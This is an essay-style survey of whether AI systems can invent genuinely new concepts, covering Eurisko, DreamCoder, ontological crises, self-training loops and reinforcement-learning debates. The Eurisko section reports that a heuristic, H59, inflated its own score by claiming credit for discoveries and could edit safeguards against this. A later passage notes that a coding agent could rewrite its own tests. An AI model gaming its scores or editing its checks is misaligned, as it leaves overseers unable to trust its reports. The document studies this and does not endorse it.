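| Model | What can be new to the agent | What the designers settle first |
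|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | States and actions | The complete process, including its rewards, and the chance of discovery |
| Karni and Vierø | Acts, consequences and links between them | How the agent ranks gambles over known consequences |
| Chandak and colleagues | Batches of actions | The states, the rewards, the hidden space and the process that releases actions |

In the first and third models, a complete set of actions exists from the start, but the agent does not have it. URMAX can run without that set, but it needs $D$, so whoever builds the agent must supply the probability of finding actions that nobody has found yet, perhaps by extrapolating from past discoveries.

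$D$ also depends only on how many actions are missing and how many attempts have failed, not on which actions the agent has already found. The chance of a new invention usually depends on which ones already exist, so a fuller model would include this dependence, as models of the adjacent possible do.

Exploring is also safe in Halpern and colleagues' model, apart from the time it takes, because it never changes the state. But a system that explores by editing its own code may break itself or lose the ability to undo the change. Near-optimal behaviour would also be impossible if new actions could keep raising the best possible reward without limit, because an agent could improve forever and there would still be no optimum for it to get close to.

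## Inventing new concepts and judging their worth

An agent that finds a new action can try it and see what reward follows. A new concept is harder to judge because it brings no reward by itself. For example, someone who thinks of prime numbers for the first time learns whether the idea was worth having only by using it on many problems.

Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap. They distinguish it from the vocabulary gap, which is the difficulty of inventing lasting primitives. They relate the vocabulary gap to theorems about what a system can't discover by retraining on its own outputs. They also propose two tests that a useful new primitive should pass.

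### Two tests for a new primitive

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the language in which a system writes its solutions, and $\mathcal{L}'$ the same language with a new primitive $\pi$ added. The definition of $\pi$ has length $L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)$. For a task $f$, let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution that the system can find within a search budget $B$, or infinity if it finds none. The first test, for a family $F$ of tasks, is

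$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f).$$

The primitive has to save more than its own definition costs. Suppose the definition takes 40 units and shortens every solution from 30 units to 20:

| Number of tasks | Total without the primitive | Total with it | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 40 + 60 = 100 | No |
| 4 | 120 | 40 + 80 = 120 | No |
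| 10 | 300 | 40 + 200 = 240 | Yes |

The second test is whether the concept lets the agent solve some tasks in the family that it could not solve within the budget before. For example, the three saved routines discussed earlier cut a search from $10^{12}$ sequences of commands to 2,197. They pass the test with a budget of a million trials but fail with a budget of $10^{12}$, because the agent could then have found the solution without them. The result can therefore depend on the speed of the computer.

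The tests don't work well together as Cao and Yang write them. If the system can't solve one of the tasks without the primitive, the right-hand side of the first test is infinite. The primitive then passes, however long its definition, if it makes every task in the family solvable, and fails if even one remains unsolved. A simple fix is to apply the first test only to tasks that the system can solve both with and without the primitive.

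Both tests also require someone to choose the family of tasks. Suppose a system meets three of the ten tasks in the table, finds that the primitive doesn't save enough to justify keeping it, and deletes it. If the other seven tasks arrive later, the system will have deleted something useful, a mistake it could have avoided by waiting. Cao and Yang similarly describe a new drug, which may need years of trials even though everyone knows what success would look like. They think the verifier gap is deeper when nobody can yet state the later tasks.

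They suggest using stand-in scores that are easy to compute, such as how much a concept compresses the available data, and correcting them whenever real results arrive. They also suggest letting a varied population of explorers keep concepts that look useless for now. They warn that a system may learn to raise a stand-in score without producing anything of value, and cite a program from the early 1980s as an example.

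### AM and Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed that program, Eurisko, from his earlier program AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts. AM started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics. One heuristic might propose generalising a concept that had already proved useful. AM kept a list of such proposals in order of priority, with reasons for each, and worked through it from the top. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reports that in one hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, and theorems such as the fact that a number has only one prime factorisation.

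This looks like a program crossing the vocabulary gap. Cao and Yang imagine showing pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never been exposed to any mathematics. They say, without citing an experiment, that no current system would come up with the concept of number. AM did arrive at numbers, but Lenat's explanation in *EURISKO* (1983) makes this less impressive.

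AM defined each concept by a short program, in the language Lisp, that checked whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a program for "list of lists". It then assumed that the new program defined a concept worth studying and looked for examples. So AM was searching among short Lisp programs, and it did well because Lisp has mathematical roots and many useful mathematical concepts have short definitions in it. AM started with the concept of a *bag*, which is like a set except that the same thing can occur in it more than once. A bag of three identical marks is already close to the number three, and for this reason Lenat himself thought that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little.

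As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and its edits stopped producing much of value. Lenat then tried the same kind of edits on heuristics, some of which had conditions or actions more than a page long, and the results were almost always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown stress how much depends on the representation and ask where the meaning of a machine's discoveries lies. A good notation helps human mathematicians too, so AM's dependence on Lisp doesn't mean it discovered nothing. But its success in mathematics was a poor guide to how it would do in a field where no one had built a suitable language.

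In Eurisko, heuristics were concepts that other heuristics could modify. These modifications began to work again after Lenat split the heuristics' long blocks of code into small parts with specific purposes, which cut the average block from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko could also define new kinds of parts when the existing kinds became overcrowded.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Most players in 1981 entered about 20 large ships, while Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them armed with many small weapons. It was good at finding loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101,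 so the first hit still left enough crew.

Lenat reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of computing, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding ones he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program, so a human supplied much of the judgement about which inventions to keep. In mathematics, Eurisko repeated many of AM's results but found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

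Eurisko also gave every heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Such tricks were hard to prevent because heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against them. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the program from changes by heuristics, to stop Eurisko from revising the credit for its own work. It could still revise its concepts and rules.

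### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder writes small programs to solve tasks and saves useful pieces of them for later. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle of three phases:

1. **Wake.** DreamCoder receives a batch of tasks, most of them in the form of a few inputs with the correct outputs. It tries programs in order of how likely its neural network rates them, and keeps up to five good solutions for each task.
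2. **Abstraction.** It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms and looks for shared pieces. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. After rewriting, both contain a piece that applies some operation to each item in a list, which programmers call *map*. DreamCoder adds a piece to its library if this makes the library and the rewritten programs shorter in total.
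3. **Dreaming.** It combines functions from the library at random to make new programs, uses those programs to generate practice problems, and solves the problems. It then trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training examples come from these invented problems and half from the real tasks.

The next cycle starts with a larger library and a better network. In the second phase, two simple programs can have about $10^{14}$ possible rewritings between them. DreamCoder stores a single copy of each part that many rewritings share, which reduces centuries of work to minutes.

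The time a search takes is roughly $b^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps in the program and $b$ is the number of plausible choices at each step. A library of saved routines makes $d$ smaller but $b$ larger. The network reduces $b$ by ruling out unlikely choices. Suppose a program takes 32 steps with ten choices at each, which gives $10^{32}$ possibilities. With a library, it might take five steps with thirty choices at each, or about 24 million possibilities. If the network then narrows the choices to ten at each step, 100,000 possibilities remain.

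DreamCoder learned to sort a list of numbers by building on simpler functions it had already learned. It first learned to pick out the items that meet a condition, then used that function to find the largest number, and then used that one to find the $n$th largest. It could then sort a list by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would have taken more than $10^{72}$ years.

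The abstraction phase applies Cao and Yang's first test automatically, since a new function must shorten other programs by more than the length of its own definition. The text-editing results bear on the second test. A typical task was to infer from "Alan Turing" becoming "A.T." that "Grace Hopper" should become "G.H.". With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 competition problems before learning and 79.6% after it. Some of that gain came from the network. Ellis and colleagues also compared the complete system with versions that lacked either the network or new library functions, and the complete system solved the most unseen problems in every kind of task they tested.

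The evidence for DreamCoder's concepts is better than the evidence Lenat had for AM's. Lenat could recognise AM's concepts as ones mathematicians use, but Ellis and colleagues measured whether DreamCoder's concepts helped with new tasks. Cao and Yang draw the same lesson from AM, and recommend testing a concept by removing it and seeing what gets worse, rather than relying on an observer's impression that something new has appeared.

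The designers still decided what DreamCoder would work on. In one experiment it learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, forming general concepts such as the inverse-square law, which covers both gravity and the force between electric charges. But Ellis and colleagues had chosen the 60 equations and generated the data from them, so DreamCoder did not have to work out which quantities were worth measuring. Everything in its library could also be written in the primitives it started with, so the library only helped it find more of a fixed set of programs within its search limit.

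### A ladder of innovation

Cao and Yang arrange AI systems in four levels according to how much of this work they do for themselves:

| Level | Concepts | Evaluator | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Fixed | The system has no loop for checking and improving its work | A chatbot answering a question |
| L1 | Fixed | People supply it, and the system uses it to improve its attempts | A coding agent with a set of tests |
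| L2 | The system adds some of its own | People supply it | DreamCoder, "AI co-scientist" systems that propose hypotheses |
| L3 | The system invents concepts, keeps them and reuses them across fields | The system revises it as its concepts grow | None |

In July 2026, Cao and Yang said, based on a survey of published systems rather than an experiment, that no current general AI system clearly reached L3. The ladder combines two properties, inventing concepts and revising standards, into one scale. Cao and Yang mention the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its evaluator along with its agents, but no level fits a system that revises its standards without inventing concepts. L2 also groups DreamCoder with systems that propose many research ideas, although proposing ideas is different from creating a concept that later ideas can build on.

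L3 may be more than a single human scientist achieves, because someone who introduces a definition usually can't settle its value alone. Cao and Yang point out that science partly solves the verifier problem by having many people follow their curiosity, with the community finding out later which concepts were fruitful. A fairer comparison for L3 might be a whole field of research over several decades.

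Mathematics is a natural place to look for a counterexample because AI systems have advanced quickly there and computers can check formal proofs. A good counterexample would be a definition that a system introduced without prompting and that then made other proofs shorter or new ones feasible. Researchers could delete the definition from a library of formal proofs and measure how much longer the other proofs become. A correct proof of a famous conjecture would not be enough, since a system might find it using only existing definitions.

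By that standard, it is too early to judge the AI mathematics of autumn 2026. Other mathematicians have had at most a few weeks to try any definition a system introduced then. Reuse in the system's own later proofs could provide evidence sooner, but someone would still have to check that the definition didn't come from the system's training data or instructions. Use by mathematicians with no stake in the system would be stronger evidence than its developer's announcement of a new idea.

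*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) requires more than a reusable concept. Its ten requirements include noticing what is wrong in a situation, acting on it, observing the consequences and then reconsidering which parts of the situation matter. A theorem prover could pass both of Cao and Yang's tests without meeting these requirements. Their tests are easier to apply, though, because they need only lengths and a search budget once someone has chosen the tasks.

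### When a goal depends on concepts that the system replaces

DreamCoder adds functions to a language without removing anything, so every expression in the old language still has a meaning. A system that replaces its concepts may lose the ones that define its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an *ontology* is the agent's model of what exists. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be clear which states of the room meet the goal.

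Defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, could avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people want the agent to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate, much as H59 manipulated its credits.

de Blanc's method is to translate the goal. Let $O_0$ be the old model, $O_1$ the new one, and $U$ a function that gives a value to each state of $O_0$. The method looks for a map $\phi$ from the *new* states to the old ones. The value of a new state is then the value of the old state it corresponds to. If it corresponds to several old states with different probabilities, its value is their average weighted by those probabilities.

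To find a good $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction and chooses the two together so that each model can imitate the other. Let $T^x$ contain the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action $x$, and let $A$ contain the probabilities of what it will see in each state. The aim is to make these mismatches small:

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

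Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For example, the first term is small if one can predict an action's result in the new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting the result there and translating it back.

de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The third column below gives the value of each new cell under the best map that de Blanc found, and the last column adds a different goal for comparison:

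| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates as hoped, and the agent still heads for the right end. The other goal, old cell 3, is less clear. Someone who chose it because it was next to the right end would now want cell 4, while someone who chose it because it was two steps from the left end would want cell 3. In a corridor of four cells these were the same place, so the old goal doesn't show which one the person meant. The map still favours cell 4 because of the corridors' structure, regardless of what the person wanted.

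de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a first attempt. It works only for models with finitely many states, it assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, and it takes too much computing for large models. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several different answers, and the published map is the best of ten attempts. The procedure also gives the best map it can find even when no good one exists. A large remaining mismatch could at least warn people that the old goal no longer fits.

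*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* proposes a condition that might limit the damage. Whenever a system adopts a new framework, it should be able to translate the old framework's valid reasoning into the new one. This would keep old conclusions available, but a goal has to give a value to every new state, and the translation may not cover them all. For example, if it matched the four old cells with the two cells at each end of the new corridor, the middle cell would have no value.

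An evaluator can have the same problem as a goal. If a coding agent replaces a project's file format, tests that read the old format will fail even if the new program is better, and someone has to rewrite the tests. If the agent does this itself, it has the same opportunity that H59 had.

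## Arguments that a program cannot exceed its starting possibilities

Lenat helped Eurisko judge its inventions, and DreamCoder's designers chose its tasks. Some researchers argue that a program that has to generate ideas, judge them and learn from them without such help can never get far beyond the possibilities it began with. One argument, from statistics, is that a system retrained on its own outputs learns only from things it could already produce. Another, from theoretical biology, is that nobody can list the uses of an object in advance, so no program can discover new ones.

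### What a model can produce at all

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes a loop with four steps. A model generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules. An evaluator accepts or rejects each one. The system adds the accepted ones to a store and retrains the model on it, which changes how likely each future output is. One of the paper's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes machine-checked proofs.

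A model's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. The statistical argument runs as follows:

1. The loop can discover only what the model generates.
2. The model generates only outputs in its support.
3. Retraining never adds anything to the support.
4. So everything the loop ever discovers was in the support at the start.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first two are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Avestimehr and colleagues present as an assumption. They list several things that could make it false, including mutation, composition, wider exploration and human guidance.

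For a language model, the third premise is usually true but rules out very little. At each step, the model normally gives every item in its vocabulary a nonzero probability, so its support contains every text up to its maximum length, including proofs nobody has found. The argument then shows only that the model won't discover anything that can't be written down, which repeats the argument from the alphabet.

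A probability above zero can still be far too small to matter. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and at each one the model makes the right choice half the time. It then needs about $2^{200}$, or $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, attempts on average. A computer making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made about $4 \times 10^{26}$. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore say that *effective support* is what matters for such models, meaning the outputs they can produce with non-negligible probability on the available computing power.

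But retraining can enlarge the effective support. If practice on easier proofs raised the model's success at each step from 50% to 99%, it would complete the 200-step proof in 13% of attempts. The proof was already in the literal support, but before retraining the model had almost no chance of producing it. So the third premise is true of literal support, but the conclusion then excludes almost nothing. The conclusion would be important if it applied to effective support, but there the premise can fail.

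### How retraining can lose ideas

The loop can also work very well in theory. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that it eventually finds every valid item in a finite domain, with probability 1, under four conditions:

- It never loses a discovery.
- Each undiscovered item keeps a large enough chance of appearing.
- The evaluator accepts each valid item with at least some fixed probability.
- The evaluator never accepts an invalid one.

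The second condition is that the probabilities of generating an undiscovered item in each round must sum to infinity over all rounds. This resembles the condition in Halpern and colleagues' model of hidden actions.

Retraining can break that condition. In the simplest version of their model, each item $x$ gets a score $s_t(x)$ in round $t$, and items already in the store score higher. Let $Q_t(x)$ be the probability of generating $x$ in round $t$, and let $L_t = \ln\big(Q_t(x)/Q_t(y)\big)$ measure the lead of $x$ over another item $y$. Retraining changes the lead to

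$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \eta\,\big(s_t(x) - s_t(y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the retraining. If an early find gains 0.5 on an undiscovered rival in every round, its lead after 20 rounds is 10 on this logarithmic scale. It is then $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the rival, if they started level.

The rival may never appear. Suppose a model can write only two valid proofs, each with a 50% chance at first, and it writes one per round. Whichever comes first gains 0.5 in every round until the other appears. The chance that the other never appears is

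$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+e^{-t/2}} \approx 27\%.$$

One remedy is to anchor each update to a fixed base distribution $B$, such as the outputs of the model before the loop began. The rule becomes

$$Q_{t+1}(x) \propto Q_t(x)^{\rho}\, B(x)^{1-\rho}\, e^{\gamma s_t(x)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}, \quad \gamma = \frac{\eta}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the anchor. Every round now shrinks the lead built up so far before adding to it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and two items that $B$ makes equally likely, the early find's advantage levels off:

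| Rounds | Advantage without an anchor | Advantage with an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 148 times | 22 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times | 71 times |
| 40 | 485 million times | 133 times |
| Limit | None | 148 times |

Anchoring preserves support because an item that starts with a positive probability under both the model and $B$ keeps a positive probability. It can't widen support because the rule multiplies the two probabilities, and the product is zero if either one is zero.

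The anchor also limits how much the system can learn. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that $Q_t(x)$ always stays between $e^{-C}B(x)$ and $e^{C}B(x)$, where $C$ depends on the strengths of the retraining and the anchor. If the loop starts from $B$ and the largest possible gain in one round is 0.5, $C$ is 5 in this example, so no output can become more than 148 times as likely as it was under $B$. The chance of producing the 200-step proof in one attempt would rise from one in $10^{60}$ to about one in $10^{58}$ at best. Getting each step right 99% of the time would require a $C$ of about 137, which means a much weaker anchor or much stronger retraining. These figures are not predictions, because the formula describes probabilities and not the training of a real neural network, but they show that a guarantee of eventually finding everything may have little practical value.

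### Errors and rising costs

So far the evaluator has made no mistakes. Suppose half of a model's outputs are invalid and the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of those. Then 0.5% of all outputs are errors that enter the store. If the evaluator accepts every valid output, errors outnumber discoveries as soon as fewer than 0.5% of outputs are both valid and new. This happens in any loop that uses up its easy discoveries while its evaluator stays the same:

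| Outputs that are valid and new | Errors among new additions to the store | Highest false-positive rate that keeps errors to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.11% |
| 0.05% | 91% | 0.011% |

An error in the store can also earn a high score, and the model learns to repeat it. Anchoring slows this down but doesn't remove the error. A proof checker avoids the problem because it rejects invalid proofs, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement being proved means what people intended.

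Even with a perfect evaluator, new discoveries take more and more outputs. Suppose the $j$-th most likely valid item has probability proportional to $1/j^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. After $E$ valid outputs, that item has appeared about $E/j^{\alpha}$ times, ignoring a constant factor. The system has probably found the items for which this number is at least 1, so it has found about the first $E^{1/\alpha}$ items. Finding $D$ items therefore takes about $D^{\alpha}$ valid outputs. Making a hundred times as many discoveries takes 1,000 times as many outputs if $\alpha = 1.5$, and about 250 times as many if $\alpha = 1.2$.

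Avestimehr and colleagues suggest values of $\alpha$ for several fields, such as 1.2 for research mathematics, as illustrations rather than measurements. Their law also depends on the ranking staying roughly the same, as it does under anchoring. DreamCoder's library functions changed the ranking by making some very long programs short. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that treating discoveries as separate items leaves out such reframing. The law is therefore a reasonable model of a system that searches an existing set of ideas, but a poor model of one whose discoveries make later discoveries easier.

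### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers have tested a version of the statistical argument on language models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers usually measure its effect by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

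Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, easy problem | 50% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, hard problem | 2% | 0.2% |
| Average pass@1 | 26% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. The original model already produced the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The six training algorithms they compared differed little. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add reasoning patterns that the original lacked. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make a model better at using abilities it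 already has, but left open that better methods might do more.

The ProRL paper, which introduced a method for much longer training, replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too narrow a range of tasks. Training might also teach a model to combine skills. For example, a model may know how to reverse a list and how to add up its first three numbers, yet almost never do one after the other when a problem calls for it. Rewarding the combination can make it common, which gives the model a useful new skill made from skills it already had.

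Experiments published in 2026 support both sides. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in one test with the model Qwen3-14B, training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the original model rarely solved, where training can make the model settle on a common wrong approach and abandon a rare correct one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed models' outputs without changing how they internally represent arithmetic errors.

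A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while others stopped being solvable. When the researchers limited the updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

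A model can hardly learn from problems it never solves, because its attempts all get the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) defends using a curriculum, which can start with problems the model sometimes solves and work up to harder ones. Whoever designs the curriculum then supplies some of the steps that lead to solving the harder problems.

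Part of this dispute is about the word "new". A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1% per attempt, so a later success could be an old ability that training amplified. The same ability can count as new or amplified, depending on how much computing power the model is allowed. If training raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, the capability is new for nearly every practical purpose when the model gets one attempt, but the model already had it if a million attempts are allowed. The same training run can therefore add capabilities at a small computing budget and remove some at a large one.

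### The uses of an engine block

The argument from biology is about objects and what one can do with them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give the example of an engine block. It was built to drive a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or something to crack coconuts on. Their reasoning is roughly:

1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
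2. Nobody can list an object's uses in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can derive only what follows from its *ontology*, the objects, properties and relations that its designers built into it.
4. So no algorithm can find new uses, and AI that consists of algorithms can't reach general intelligence.

The second premise is plausible because what counts as a use depends on someone's goals, skills and surroundings, all of which change. Roli and colleagues claim only that nobody can know all the uses beforehand, not that there are infinitely many. They also point out that you can't infer from a block being heavy enough to hold down paper whether its corners will break a nut.

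However, the premise that every list leaves out some use doesn't show that any particular use is out of reach of every program. Nobody can list the emails that people will write next year, but a spam filter can sort each one as it arrives. To find a use for an engine block, a program needs ways of acting on it and a test of the result. A test of whether the coconut is open doesn't mention engine blocks, and it works equally well for rocks, hammers and uses nobody has thought of.

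Roli and colleagues discuss a robot in almost this position. It has to open a coconut, and the only tool around is an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and discover that it is hard and sharp. They ask how the robot could know that this matters and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. They argue that if the solution takes several steps, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer, so reaching the end is "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

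Roli and colleagues' objection is about time, since they concede that the robot could succeed by luck. Suppose the robot has 20 possible moves and needs a particular sequence of five. With no sign of progress, it may have to try all $20^5 = 3.2$ million sequences. If it can recognise each correct move as it makes it, it needs at most $5 \times 20 = 100$ trials. Roli and colleagues are right that this difference is crucial, but they don't show that a program can never have signs of progress, such as a crack in the shell.

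They also concede that people can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it left out, but add that this process never ends, so no model is ever complete. If people can add each missing behaviour once someone notices it, the argument has to show that no program could do the same. Incompleteness alone doesn't show this. For example, a program given any list of total computable functions can construct one that is missing from the list.

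### What counts as built in

The third premise depends on how much the ontology includes. Roli and colleagues compare a program to a set of LEGO bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways, all fixed by the shapes of the bricks. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make parts that the designers never defined. A program limited to concepts such as "brick" and "stud" couldn't describe half a brick. But a robot with a camera and a real cutter can cut a brick, photograph the result and test whether the new piece fits, without needing a list of possible cuts.

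Roli and colleagues might answer that the designers chose the camera, so the ontology included every possible image from the start. But then it already contains an image of every use a camera could record, and being confined to it hardly limits the system. If the ontology instead contains only the concepts the designers wrote down, a learning system can add to it, as DreamCoder did when it created a function that finds the largest number in a list. The premise that a program is confined to its ontology is therefore either too weak to support the conclusion or doubtful for systems that learn.

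Roli and colleagues consider deep learning, in which a network finds patterns that nobody specified. They reply that designers choose the variables and the function that the training maximises, so the ontology is still there implicitly. This is a fair description of most training. But people are also born with particular senses and don't choose to feel hunger, and Roli and colleagues don't think this stops people from finding new uses for things.

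Roli and colleagues' argument works better for sealed systems than for robots that handle real objects. In Avida, a simulation of evolving programs, the digital organisms can learn to use a new food source only because the designers made it edible. Roli and colleagues think this is why such simulations stop producing anything fundamentally new. A robot's designers don't have to know or write down everything that real objects can do.

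### Relevance and staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends a somewhat weaker form of the conclusion, calling true general intelligence in algorithms "extremely unlikely". The argument starts with how living things maintain themselves. A cell makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in the right internal conditions. The cell maintains those conditions by controlling what passes through its membrane, which is made of the same proteins and fats. Each part helps to make the others, and keeping this process going gives the organism a goal that nobody assigned to it.

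An algorithm, by contrast, gets its goals and its surroundings from people. In Jaeger's terms, it operates in a *small world*, where every problem is already defined, while organisms live in a *large world* of scarce and misleading information. Solving a problem in a large world requires first working out what is relevant. But that is itself a search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. Jaeger thinks organisms escape this regress because some things matter to their survival. A bacterium, for example, has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison.

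In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop this into a theory of how organisms turn vague problems into definite ones. In their account, an organism sets competing strategies against each other and switches between them as circumstances change. They compare this process to natural selection and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it, because an organism's goals, actions and opportunities help to create one another.

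One reply is that the origin of a goal seems to make no difference to finding the means. A cook whose boss orders her to open a coconut is just as able as a hungry cook to discover that she can crack it on an engine block. Jaeger's account may explain what it is to act on one's own behalf, but whether a system can solve problems its designers didn't foresee is a separate question.

The bacterium is also a difficult example for the theory. Its mechanisms for detecting food evolved through variation and selection, and they work well enough without solving the problem of relevance in general. A trained network could have imperfect mechanisms of the same kind. To rule this out, Jaeger would have to show that training can't do what evolution did. The comparison with natural selection makes that harder to show, because programs can also use variation and selection.

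Roli and colleagues also claim that an algorithm's inputs completely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does arises from its own history. But an algorithm can have memory. A language model's answer depends on parameters shaped by its training, and an agent's next action may depend on notes it made last week. Jaeger maintains that an algorithm always sees everything in its world, but a coding agent doesn't see what is in a file until it opens it.

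Finally, Roli and colleagues consider an objection they call "quite serious", that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency. They answer that their theory explains more about living things, including how they repair themselves. That may be a good reason to prefer it as a theory of biology, but if an imitation could do everything a real agent does, the theory would not limit what AI systems can achieve.

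### What tools, experiments and people add

Both arguments are strongest when a program receives nothing from outside, and a tool relaxes that condition a little. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models wrote small programs that simulate causes and effects. Running a program gives the correct answer to questions such as what would have happened if one variable had been different. Training on those answers improved a model's causal reasoning even when it had written the simulators itself, although Astorga and colleagues tested only one round of this. Because the computer reliably answers the questions the model supplies, this is a way to cut the evaluator's error rate.

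The models also did better when they built simulators one piece at a time. A small model asked to turn a written stroke-severity scale into a program succeeded in 52 of 100 trials when it worked step by step, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once. Every possible program was within the model's support in both cases, so the procedure changed only the effective support.

However, a simulator contains only what someone put into it. If it leaves out how a drug affects the liver, no number of runs will reveal that the drug is toxic. An experiment can reveal this because its result comes from the actual drug and liver. Likewise, a program that simulates the block as a weight without corners will never reveal that the block can crack a coconut, but a robot might, by dropping a coconut on the real block.

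A person can help a system in several ways at once. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, the number of discoveries increases by a factor of roughly

$$A_{\text{guide}} \times A_{\text{verify}} \times A_{\text{gen}}.$$

Suppose an expert's advice raises the share of outputs that are valid and new from 0.1% to 1%, her reviews raise the share of those that the system accepts from 50% to 80%, and her own ideas add 5% more discoveries. Together, these multiply the number of discoveries by 10 × 1.6 × 1.05, or about 17. Her advice can also widen the range of outputs the model can produce, if she suggests something it would never have produced otherwise. For example, she could tell the robot to look for something hard with an edge.

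The formula does not require the adviser to be human. Another AI model with different training, or a search engine, could also be the adviser. Where one draws the boundary would then determine whether the system had gone beyond its starting possibilities or had found them in a larger system.

Outside help can also be slow and expensive. If a candidate drug costs one cent to generate and $100 to test in a laboratory, making generation free would allow only 0.01% more tests on the same budget. A system with these costs would gain much more from choosing better experiments than from generating candidates faster.

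## Forecasting abilities that nobody can list in advance

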